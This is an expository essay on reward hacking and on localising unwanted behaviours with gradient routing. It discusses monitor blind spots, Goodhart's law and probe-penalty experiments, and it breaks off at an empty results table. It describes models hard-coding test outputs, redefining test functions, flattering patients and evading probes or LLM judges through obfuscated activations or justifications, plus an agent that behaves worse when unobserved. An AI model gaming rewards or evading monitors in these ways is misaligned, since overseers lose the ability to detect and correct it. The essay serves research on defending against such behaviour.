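# Localised behaviours in neural networks and their robustness to proxy optimisation

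## Proxies, penalties and what it means to localise a behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules that someone wrote. These numbers, called weights or parameters, set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The values that pass through those units while the network handles a particular input are called activations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build large language models from such networks in stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and fine-tuning then adapts it with smaller, chosen datasets or with feedback on its answers. Nobody normally decides which weights will hold what at either stage. Localisation researchers study whether developers could decide this,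 at least for the behaviours they would like to remove.

### How training changes a network

Training needs a single number for how badly the network did on a batch of examples, called the loss. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward sweep through the layers, and the training program then moves every weight a small step downhill:

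θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule moves every weight with a non-zero slope, regardless of its location, so a newly learned behaviour can end up spread across whatever weights were useful for it. But the gradient for a batch is a sum of contributions from single examples, so a developer can change which weights a given example may move.

In supervised fine-tuning the examples contain the answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own answers, scores each with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm of this kind, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an "advantage":

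advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The formula does not include how an answer earned its reward. The model trains on its own answers, so behaviour reinforced in one round appears more often in the next round's training data.

### Proxies and monitors

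Developers can rarely measure what they want (correct code, honest advice) across every answer a model gives in training, so they use a proxy evaluation, a measurable stand-in for the property they care about. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three training environments around such proxies. The first rewards code for passing its tests, and the model can get the reward by redefining the function that runs them. The second, a medical chat environment, gives partial credit for agreeing with the patient, even when the patient is wrong. In the third, the model writes short biographies and is scored partly on the number of facts, so it can gain by adding many facts, some of them wrong.

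Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the developer did not intend. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers flagged it as a practical safety problem in 2016 and formally defined it in 2022. The paper also cites evidence that reward hacking increases as training optimises an imperfect proxy more strongly.

The obvious remedy is to add a second measurement using a monitor, a classifier that reads a model's outputs or internals and flags unwanted behaviour, though imperfectly. Wong and colleagues used two kinds. One was an LLM judge, a separate language model that scored each answer from 0 to 10 using a general description of reward hacking, and the other was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. They converted each monitor's scores into a yes or no with a threshold set to flag about 5% of innocent validation examples.

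How a monitor errs can matter more than how often. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy these did as well as, or better than, real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking, presumably because random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to learn. A blind spot does contain one: it is a form of the unwanted behaviour that the monitor systematically fails to flag. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built blind spots into their experiments on purpose. In one toy environment the model earns extra reward for padding its answers with intensifiers, and the monitor catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but never "indeed". A model that ends training with "indeed" in every answer would be following a monitor-exploiting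 policy, meaning that it keeps the unwanted behaviour in forms the monitor misses. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's way of choosing outputs.)

### What to do with a flag

Suppose a model writes four answers to one coding prompt: an honest solution, a hack that the monitor flags, a hack in its blind spot, and an honest failure. The proxy reward is 1 for each of the first three and 0 for the failure. The mean is 0.75, so before scaling by the standard deviation, both hacks get the same advantage as the honest solution, +0.25.

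A direct penalty subtracts from the reward of any answer the monitor flags. Taking 1 point off the flagged hack changes the rewards to 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Training then pushes the flagged hack down (−0.5) and the honest solution and the unflagged hack up (+0.5 each). The developer could instead filter the flagged answer out of the batch, which leaves rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Training again pushes up both the honest solution and the unflagged hack, by about 0.33 each.

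The remaining option is to leave the rewards alone and use the flag to choose which parameters the example updates. The flagged hack updates only a set of removable parameters, which the developer deletes before deployment. This method is called gradient routing. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced it as a way to control which parts of a network learn what, by masking gradients according to the data. The unflagged hack, however, still earns its +0.25 and updates the whole network. Deleting the removable parameters helps with it only if most of what the network learns from unflagged hacks also ends up in those parameters, a tendency known as absorption.

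Penalties and filters work well when the labels are accurate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model that had picked up hacking during fine-tuning. All of them brought the hacking rate below 20%, but only a flat penalty and a one-time filter on the fine-tuning data also preserved legitimate performance. With the filter, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Every remedy relied on some access to the true reward or to whether an answer was a hack, which a developer with a faulty monitor lacks. When Wong and colleagues used realistic monitors to decide which answers to penalise, models learned to evade both probes and judges.

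Filtering can also remove a lot of harmless data in pre-training, where the datasets are enormous and the labels are inexpensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets at 44% precision. More than half of what it removes is harmless, and using it discards over 8% of the training data.

### Readable, necessary, confined

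Routing and deleting makes sense only if the behaviour is in the part that the developer deletes. But "the behaviour is located here" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the strongest.

An invented network with two internal units, A and B, illustrates the difference. Both units output 1 when the user has expressed an opinion and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and flatters the user when the total exceeds 0.5.

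Suppose first that the output gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. A probe trained on A predicts flattery perfectly, because A is 1 exactly when the network flatters. But deleting A changes nothing, since the output doesn't depend on it, so the behaviour is only *readable* at A.

Real probes have the same limitation. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and reads off a prediction. Its success shows that the information is present, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warned that it is less obvious what else one may infer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to probing's reliance on information (activity that correlates with something upstream) rather than use (activity that plays a role downstream). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals,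 adds that the probe may have found a feature that merely correlates with the target, or may be powerful enough to compute the property by itself. To guard against an overpowered probe, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. This does not show whether the network uses what the probe found.

Now set the weight on A to 1 and the weight on B to 0.4. When the user voices an opinion the total is 1.4 and the network flatters. Delete A and the total falls to 0.4, under the threshold, so the flattery stops on every input. A is *necessary*. The test is ablation, which means switching off or deleting a part of the network, and Barez and colleagues express the result as a score:

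necessity = 1 − (average strength of the behaviour with the part ablated ÷ average strength with the network intact)

Unit A scores 1, the maximum. The entire first layer of almost any network would also score 1, because the network can do nothing without it. Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for specificity, checked by measuring how the ablation affects other behaviours.

Even a specific and necessary part may hold only some of the mechanism. In the example, B still carries the signal, so a little fine-tuning that raises its weight from 0.4 to just above 0.5 brings all the flattery back.

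A behaviour is localised in the strict sense, or *confined* to a part, when nothing elsewhere in the network can produce it, even after more training. In the invented network, flattery would be confined to A only if B responded to something unrelated, such as the length of the message. Deleting A would then leave no trace of the signal for training to amplify, so training would have to build a new detector of opinions before flattery could return.

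Ordinary language models are probably more like the network with the spare copy in B. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) is ablated, another layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw the same across model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads, the subunits of those layers. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Because models can compensate in this way without retraining, an ablation with little effect does not prove that the ablated part was idle. Finding where a fact seems to be stored also does not settle where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that one can overwrite a fact by changing weights somewhere other than the place the standard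 tracing method identifies.

Strict confinement is an unrealistic standard for a trainable network, since a large network can learn nearly any behaviour afresh with enough data. A more sensible standard is a network that never learned the behaviour. Recovery fine-tuning allows this comparison by retraining a network on examples of what the developer removed and measuring how fast it returns. Shilov and colleagues tested a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, from which they had removed biology by localising it and deleting that part of the model. The model needed 92 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text to return to the baseline. A comparison model that had learned biology normally and then undergone an unlearning procedure needed 13 million. Models trained without the articles labelled as biology needed between 85 and 92 million, so by this measure deletion was about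 as effective as never teaching the model biology.

### Behaviours and capabilities

Knowledge of biology is a capability, something a network can do or supply if a prompt or further training draws it out. Reward hacking is a behaviour, something the network tends to do in given conditions, and it mostly relies on capabilities that the developer wants to keep. For example, a model that can edit a test file for good reasons can also edit one to cheat. Ward and colleagues explicitly target the propensity to hack. They point out that a model that declines to hack even when instructed to may be undesirable, because it is not following the user's instructions.

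The distinction affects how to read a recovery test. If a model relearns biology after a handful of examples, the removal failed. But a quick return to hacking once the reward favours it again may show only that the model still knows how to write code. To conclude more, one would need to know how quickly a comparable model that had never hacked learns to do so. The distinction also matters for penalties. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) warned that penalising a capability on particular data can give the model an incentive to keep the capability but not show it on that data.

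Developers can confine a behaviour to part of a network in three broad ways. They can choose an architecture with separate modules, so that different tasks run through different parts. They can regularise the network by adding a loss term that penalises dense or overlapping connections, in the hope that each behaviour settles into a few components. They can also leave the architecture and loss largely unchanged and control which parameters each example updates during training.

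With any of these methods, the monitor flags only some of the misbehaviour. Confining the flagged forms to a part of the network that will be deleted is of limited use if the model learns the unflagged forms in the part that is deployed. Experiments therefore need to test whether the deployed model misbehaves less when the flag determines which part of the network learns from an example than when it lowers the example's reward or removes the example from training. The comparison needs to use the same proxy reward and the same monitor blind spot, count the misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and measure how much of the intended skill is lost with the deleted part.

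## Why a penalty can miss the behaviour, and what localising it could change

Let R(y) be the proxy reward for an answer y, and let M(y) be 1 if the monitor flags y and 0 if it doesn't. A direct penalty of size c changes the reward to

R(y) − c·M(y)

When M is 0, the penalised reward R − cM equals R, so the penalty doesn't change the order of the unflagged answers, whatever the value of c. If a hack that the monitor misses scores higher than honest work under R, it also scores higher under R − cM. Raising c lowers the scores of flagged answers, and a large enough c puts them all below the unflagged ones. Training then amounts to maximising R over the answers that the monitor doesn't flag, and the highest-scoring of those may be a hack.

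A penalty fails only if its blind spot contains behaviour that gets more reward than doing the task properly, and training finds that behaviour. The algebra alone doesn't prove that this will happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a case where a faulty proxy does no harm. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its error is the same for every answer, so it still ranks them correctly. But harmful errors can be close to the model's initial behaviour, because training can make a mistake more likely that the model already makes occasionally. In the toy environment that rewards intensifiers, Ward and colleagues measured a hack rate of 8.0% before any training. Most of that (6.4 percentage points) was already in the form the monitor misses, so training had little left to discover.

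### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once someone optimises it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart is a purely statistical effect. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scores also picks favourable noise, so the selected cases turn out somewhat worse than they looked. This happens with every inexact measure, though in this simple model higher scores still go with better outcomes. Extremal Goodhart, which is more serious for monitors, occurs when the measure works in the region where someone checked it but fails in the region where optimisation ends up. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads systematically low beyond the speeds it was built for. Similarly, a monitor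 with a blind spot can be accurate on the hacks the developer tested it on but wrong about the ones that survive the penalty.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may be better on average because they are more informative, but a model rewarded for length can add words without adding information. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. The paper treats the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, and warns that its results may not hold for models that can. The penalty argument does not require an adversary, because ordinary reinforcement can produce a policy that exploits the monitor even in a network that contains no representation of the monitor.

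Over-optimising a measure can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails favouring harm. The toy environments of Ward and colleagues loosely illustrate this range. In one, a model that says a banana is "indeed yellow" has still named the right colour. In another, the hack is to copy out an unsorted list instead of sorting it, so a model can't both hack and do the task.

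Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could rule such trouble out in advance. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The intensifier environment allows this. A correct answer earns 1.0, and each distinct intensifier adds 0.1, up to 0.3. A policy that is always right and uses no intensifiers scores 1.0 on both the task and the proxy. A policy that is right nine times in ten and always uses three intensifiers scores 0.9 on the task but 1.2 on the proxy. A penalty that makes every flagged word worthless narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A policy that is right 19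 times in 20 and always adds the unflagged word "indeed" still scores 0.95 on the task and 1.05 on the penalised proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither reward is constant, some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. This remains true when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy are considered, but a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies.

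This theorem covers only finite environments. It applies to any set that contains some policy together with all of that policy's near neighbours, even if the set is much smaller than the set of all policies. Infinite sets with no such region can go either way. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", and stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a reward is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises the definition as too strict and proposes a replacement. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Under this definition, the proxy in the intensifier environment is not hackable if the true reward is accuracy alone, since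 the best-scoring policy is always right as well as always padding. It may be hackable if the true reward also penalises padding. The newer definition is therefore less strict, but whether it classes a proxy as hackable depends partly on what the developer includes in the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, to prevent reward hacking, developers must limit the available policies, control the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether. Adding a penalty gives developers a better proxy to optimise, but it does none of these things. Gradient routing also leaves the proxy hackable, and lets the model hack it, but the developer then deploys a different policy from the one that earned the reward.

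### How gradient routing works

*Gradient Routing* defines the operation on the network's computational graph, in which each node is a calculation and each edge passes one node's output to another. Let v be a node, and let u range over the nodes that take v's output as an input. For a given training example, the routed derivative of the loss L is

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

starting from ∂̃L/∂̃L = 1 at the loss itself. Without the factor α this is the chain rule of ordinary backpropagation. The developer chooses α for each edge and each example. A value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. Suppose v feeds only one node u, which changes by 3 for each unit of change in v, and the loss changes by 2 for each unit of change in u. The ordinary derivative is 6. With α = 0 it is 0, so the example has no effect on the weights that produced v, at least by that path.

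In code this takes one line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output. The function `detach()`, known as a stop-gradient, returns the same number but marks it as a constant, so the software computes no gradient through it. If `act` is 4, the line gives 0 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 4 when the mask is 0, and also gives 4 when the mask is 1. The mask therefore changes only the backward sweep, and the network's output stays the same. The removable parameters can thus help to produce an answer even when the developer has blocked that answer from updating anything else.

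Detaching an activation also cuts off the earlier layers that feed it. Ward and colleagues avoid this by masking the gradients of the parameters directly. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes a pretrained model and adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, in parallel with the existing neurons of each layer. One adapter holds the retained parameters and the other holds the removable parameters. Leaving out a common scaling factor, the gradients are:

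- retained parameters: unflagged answers + 0 × flagged answers + anchor answers
- removable parameters: unflagged answers + 2 × flagged answers

The anchor answers come from anchor updates, which are training steps with the removable parameters switched off. Without these updates, training would never directly optimise the configuration the developer means to deploy.

### Four answers to one question

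Ward and colleagues list rewards for four possible answers to the question of what colour a banana is. The table treats the four answers as one GRPO group. Its advantages are calculated from those rewards for illustration, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and are not experimental results.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage with no monitor | Advantage with a penalty of 2 | Advantage with routing | Parameters that routing updates |
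|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (honest) | 1.0 | +0.175 | +1.175 | −0.05 | both sets |
| Actually yellow (flagged) | 1.1 | +0.275 | −0.725 | +0.05 | removable only |
| Indeed yellow (unflagged hack) | 1.1 | +0.275 | +1.275 | +0.05 | both sets |
| Actually green (flagged, wrong) | 0.1 | −0.725 | −1.725 | −0.95 | removable only |

With the penalty, the rewards become 1.0, −0.9, 1.1 and −1.9, and their mean is −0.175. The unflagged hack has the largest advantage in the group. A penalty of 10 would give it an advantage of 5.275, against 5.175 for the honest answer, so the difference remains 0.1.

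Early in training, a difference of 0.1 is probably negligible beside the effect of the penalty. But if the penalty eliminates flagged answers, the small bonus for the blind-spot hack can become the whole training signal. A group might then contain two honest answers at 1.0 and two "indeed" answers at 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so after scaling the honest answers get −1 and the hacks get +1.

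Under routing, GRAFT takes the baseline from the unflagged answers alone, which is (1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 1.05. Ward and colleagues chose this because flagged answers tend to score higher than the rest. Including them in the baseline would usually leave the answers that train the retained parameters with negative advantages on average, and deployed performance became less stable. (This group happens to be an exception, because one of its flagged answers is wrong.)

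The retained parameters still receive advantages of −0.05 for the honest answer and +0.05 for the unflagged hack, just as they would if the developer had filtered out the two flagged answers. Routing alone therefore does not block hacks in the blind spot. If routing does better than filtering, the removable parameters must be part of the reason, since they are active while the model writes its answers and while training computes the loss.

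### What might keep unflagged hacks out of the retained parameters

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms: preempted exploration, inoculation and absorption.

Preempted exploration concerns which answers the model tries. Under a penalty, the flagged hack no longer increases reward, so training moves towards whatever behaviour still does. Routing leaves the hack's reward in place, so a model that already earns full reward with it has little to gain from finding a subtler one. In the extreme case where only one answer in a group goes unflagged, GRAFT's baseline is that answer's own reward, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the retained parameters.

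If this mechanism is at work, unflagged hacks should stay rare in the answers that the full model writes during training. Ward and colleagues saw this in their 8-billion-parameter experiment. But the mechanism can't account for the toy environments in which the full model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout. It also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the dataset is fixed and the model doesn't explore. And it can keep out honest answers too. In some settings the full model came to produce only hacks, which left no honest answers for training to reinforce.

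Inoculation can reduce the size of updates to the retained parameters. Training computes the loss with both the retained and removable parameters switched on. If the removable parameters already make an unflagged hack likely, training on an example of that hack changes the retained parameters only slightly, because the gradient shrinks as the hack's probability rises. For a single choice with probability p, the slope of log p with respect to the choice's score before normalisation is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.90 to 0.05 as p rises from 0.10 to 0.95.

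This reasoning applies directly to supervised fine-tuning, where the number of hacks in the data is fixed. Reinforcement learning is less straightforward, because the model produces a hack more often as it becomes more likely. For a single two-way choice in which the hack has probability p, the average push on the score is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.09 at p = 0.10, rises to 0.25 at p = 0.50, and falls to about 0.05 at p = 0.95. Inoculation might therefore protect the retained parameters only after the removable ones have made the hack nearly certain. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training runs reach that point fast enough.

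Inoculation does not seem to be the full explanation. If it were, a developer could get the same protection as GRAFT by training an adapter on flagged hacks beforehand and freezing it, but GRAFT did better than such an adapter in Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment.

Absorption concerns how an update divides between the two sets of parameters. If the score for a hack is the sum of two terms, one from each set, and each term is a weight multiplied by a feature's activation, then the gradient on each weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Suppose the removable parameters contain a hacking feature with activation 1, and the closest feature in the retained parameters has activation 0.1. The removable weight then moves ten times as far, and its contribution to the score changes a hundred times as much, because the larger movement is multiplied by the larger activation.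 Features that are already useful therefore tend to get stronger, and there is less reason for new ones to form elsewhere.

*Gradient Routing* introduced the term "absorption" in a somewhat broader sense. There, routing a limited set of examples creates features that are relevant to a wider task. Those features reduce the error on related examples that the developer did not route, so the network doesn't learn the same features again elsewhere. Ward and colleagues call this reduction in error inoculation. It is useful to separate inoculation from absorption because they predict different measurements. Inoculation predicts that unflagged hacks will cause smaller updates to the retained parameters, while absorption predicts that a larger share of each update will go to the removable parameters, whatever its total size. The evidence for the second prediction is thin so far. Earlier pre-training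 work reported such a separation in gradient sizes, but Ward and colleagues did not see a strong one in exploratory runs.

Absorption should work in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as long as the removable parameters are used to process the unflagged examples. *Gradient Routing* found no absorption in an architecture where only one specialised module per layer was active at a time. This is expected, because a module cannot reduce the error on examples for which it is inactive.

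The two sets of parameters must also be able to respond differently to the same example. Suppose each adapter were a full matrix added to the same weight matrix W, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The loss depends only on the sum, so its gradients with respect to Δ₁ and Δ₂ are always equal. Every unflagged hack would then change both adapters equally, no matter what the removable one had already learned. Ward and colleagues suspect a weaker version of this problem in LoRA adapters, a common type that adds a compressed matrix to existing weights. LoRA adapters gave poorer localisation in their tests, and GRAFT uses separate neurons instead.

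Inoculation and absorption both require what the removable parameters learn from flagged hacks to generalise to unflagged ones. This is likely if "actually" and "indeed" draw on a common feature for padding an answer. But if the flagged hack rewrites a test file and the unflagged one gives a subtly misleading explanation, the two may share nothing that the removable parameters could absorb.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

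GRAFT doubles the gradient from flagged answers to the removable parameters. Early in training, when the two adapters are much alike, an unflagged answer changes the model's behaviour through both adapters, while a flagged answer changes it through only one. Without a correction, the full model would learn a flagged hack about half as fast as an unflagged hack with the same advantage. It would then drift towards hacks that the monitor misses, even though the reward was unchanged. As Ward and colleagues put it, the monitor would act indirectly as a reward signal. Doubling the gradient corrects this difference, provided that the adapters are the same size.

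The balance is only approximate. If absorption works well, the removable adapter would have received most of the update from a hack anyway, so doubling overcompensates. If its share were 90%, for example, a flagged hack would have 1.8 times the effect of an equivalent unflagged one. This error seems safer than the reverse because it favours hacks the monitor can detect, but whether the monitor flags a hack still affects what the model learns to do.

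The optimiser can also undo the correction. Adam, a standard algorithm for choosing step sizes, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If that estimate includes the factors of 0 and 2, the division largely cancels the change in scale that the factors were meant to produce. GRAFT therefore computes the estimate from gradients without the factors and applies the factors only to the update.

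A reward-based correction may be impossible if the model knows more than its supervisor. *Gradient Routing* uses a small grid in which an agent can walk to a diamond, which the developer wants, or a ghost, which the developer doesn't want. In some episodes, the supervisor can see which square the agent reached. In the others, the supervisor sees only that the agent arrived somewhere. The agent can see the squares and whether the supervisor can see which one it reaches.

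Any reward computed from the supervisor's information must assign the same value, u, to an unobserved diamond and an unobserved ghost. Rewards in this environment shrink by a factor of 0.97 with each step. If a ghost is two steps away and a diamond is four, no value of u makes the agent choose the diamond. Reaching the ghost is worth about 0.94u and reaching the diamond about 0.89u, so the ghost is the better choice when u is positive. When u is negative, the agent does best to avoid both, and when u is zero, it has no reason to prefer either.

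*Gradient Routing* concludes that no reward function can specify the desired behaviour. This is true if the reward can depend only on what the supervisor sees, but a reward with access to the type of square would work. The conclusion also depends on the agent knowing when it is observed. If the developer could hide this from the agent, rewards from the observed episodes would teach it to prefer diamonds everywhere, because it couldn't behave differently in the unobserved ones.

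Routing uses the same incomplete labels differently. When the supervisor sees the agent reach a ghost, the update goes only to a module set aside for ghosts, and at deployment the developer relies on the diamond module. This builds into the network an assumption that seeking ghosts is one skill, whether or not anyone is watching, and that it will collect in one place. If that assumption holds, routing can succeed when every available reward fails, even though the supervisor gains no information about the unobserved episodes.

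### Does routing escape Goodhart's law?

*Gradient Routing* calls the use of labels to shape a network's internals "mechanistic supervision" and argues that it avoids Goodhart's law. This is partly right, because a model gets no extra reward for evading a monitor whose verdict never enters the reward. If a hack can become gradually less detectable without reducing task reward, a penalty gives the model an incentive to take each step, and routing removes that incentive. This is the main theoretical attraction of localising a behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the network.

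But the labels are still a proxy, and because they decide what the retained parameters learn from, a systematic mistake in them becomes a systematic mistake in the deployed model. Honest work that the monitor flags trains only the part the developer deletes, while a hack that it misses trains both parts, with an outcome that depends on the mechanisms above. In one toy environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the forms of hacking that the monitor caught with those it missed, and the deployed model then hacked about 60% of the time. The method is so sensitive to which half of the hacks the proxy covers that it has not escaped the problem of imperfect proxies.

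A developer can also end up optimising against the monitor by choosing among trained models. Wahi argues that selecting among finished outputs can exploit a scorer's errors without changing a model's weights, and the same reasoning applies to selecting among finished models. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a model whose hacks the monitor misses, and that such a model looks better than the others on every available measure. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the best-looking one will then pick a hacking model about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate in their 8-billion-parameter experiment on proxy reward and flagged hacks, exactly the quantities a real developer could observe. This is realistic, but it is also selection on a proxy. Such selection applies much weaker pressure than thousands of gradient steps, but the pressure grows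 with every run the developer compares.

Anchor updates are the most direct way for the behaviour to return, because they train the deployed configuration itself. They therefore need a reward the developer can trust. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues used a separate set of coding problems without the loophole. They acknowledge that hack-free environments may be hard to obtain, and a developer could also wrongly judge an environment to be hack-free. In the toy environments they found no suitable substitute, so they used the original environment and subtracted 2 from the reward of any flagged answer. Each batch there had 512 routed answers and 128 anchor answers, so a fifth of the training data used R − cM, the reward whose weakness the penalty argument describes.

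With the removable parameters switched off in those steps, neither inoculation nor absorption can protect the retained ones. They are protected only if the retained model rarely produces a blind-spot hack, because the anchor reward then has little to reinforce. If such hacks became common in the anchor answers, the penalty would favour them just as it does in ordinary training. Ward and colleagues note that with no routed answers, this version of GRAFT becomes a plain reward penalty. The right mix of routed and anchor answers presumably depends on how likely the retained model is to find the blind spot by chance.

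Routing also gives the developer less control than a penalty. A penalty acts on the behaviour that will be deployed, while routing relies on a later deletion to remove the right parameters. Honest answers update both sets of parameters, so deleting the removable set may also delete part of the skill those answers teach. *Gradient Routing* concedes that when a wanted and an unwanted capability depend on the same parts of the network, removing one may necessarily damage the other, and claims only that localisation could make this trade-off less severe. Ward and colleagues accordingly don't present routing as a general replacement for penalties. A developer with several monitors could use some to set the reward and others to route. This would make most sense if the monitors used for the reward were those whose blind spots are hardest for training to reach.

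## Experiments that penalise a monitor's score directly

Penalising a monitor's score can reward deception that the monitor misses, yet some models trained this way turn out honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026) maps which training settings lead to each outcome. In its coding environment, a model receives a short Python problem and the test case that will be used to grade its answer. A length penalty makes hard-coding the expected output the best strategy. The monitor is a probe that checks the model's activations for signs of deception, and its score is subtracted from the reward.

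Taufeeque and colleagues call the environment realistic because, unlike earlier studies, it does not reward harmful output directly. Wong and colleagues are less convinced, since the length penalty still primes the model to hack. Their own coding environment has no such penalty.

### Changed activations and changed answers

Training in the Atlas environment can end in three ways. The model may stay honest. It may keep hard-coding while its internal representations change so that the probe no longer fires, which Taufeeque and colleagues call obfuscated activations. Or it may change what it writes, typically by adding a justification for the hack, which they call an obfuscated policy.

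When training lowers a probe's score, the model's activations or its answers may have changed. Researchers can tell which by feeding the trained model's answer to the original model and running the probe there. If a hack scores 0.9 on the original model's activations and 0.1 on the trained model's, the activations for the same text have changed. If it scores 0.1 on both, the probe misses that hack even in the original model.

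The activations changed even when the probe played no part in the reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a LessWrong essay that defends some uses of model internals in training, reports that general deception probes had an AUC of about 0.99 before reinforcement learning, meaning they scored a random hack above a random honest answer about 99% of the time. Afterwards the AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the probe's score to the reward did not make the activations drift further.

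A new probe trained on the coding answers still identified hard-coding perfectly, so the information was still readable, but not where the old probes measured. The share of responses that called hard-coding acceptable also rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the models may have come to represent the hack as something other than deception.

This drift is also a problem for gradient routing, because ordinary training could make a probe's labels wrong even if the reward never includes the probe's score.

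### The settings that produced honest models

Taufeeque and colleagues found honest policies when two settings were high enough. One was the weight on the probe's score. The other was the strength of KL regularisation, a charge for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Let ψ(y) be a monitor score between 0 and 1, λ the weight on it, π the model in training and π₀ the model before training. Training then tries to maximise

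average of [R(y) − λψ(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term averages log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the model being trained gives. An answer that has become 100 times more likely contributes log 100, or about 4.6, and β scales the penalty.

Write r(y) for the penalised reward R(y) − λψ(y). If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of answer a against answer b would be

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

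Suppose the original model writes a blind-spot hack once for every 1,000 honest failures, and the hack earns 1 point more. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes about one hack for every 370 honest failures. With β = 0.1, it writes 22 hacks for every honest failure. With β = 0.0001, the exponent is 10,000 and the KL term has almost no effect. These numbers don't predict any particular run, because real training stops short of the optimum and training programs differ in how they scale rewards and measure the divergence. They do show that a high β can keep a blind-spot hack rare if the original model rarely produced it.

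The LessWrong essay reports that, with enough of both, honest policies passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to hack. This held for all four models in the Atlas study, so in that study at least, the settings that prevented evasion did not reduce performance. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) places β = 0.0001 in the part of the Atlas's range where hacking and evasion are common.

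Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for direct penalties in *HACKTRACE*. They applied the same form of penalty to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which had up to three turns to write a program, see test results and revise. They compared two probes. The generation probe uses activations the model produces anyway while writing its answer. The self-report probe, a type Taufeeque and colleagues had used, needs an extra pass after a program appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes".

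The table shows cheating on held-out problems during 120 training steps, as a percentage of the answers that passed the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues call two training conditions "correct" and "mixed".

| Condition | KL coefficient β | Penalty weight λ | No penalty | Generation probe | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
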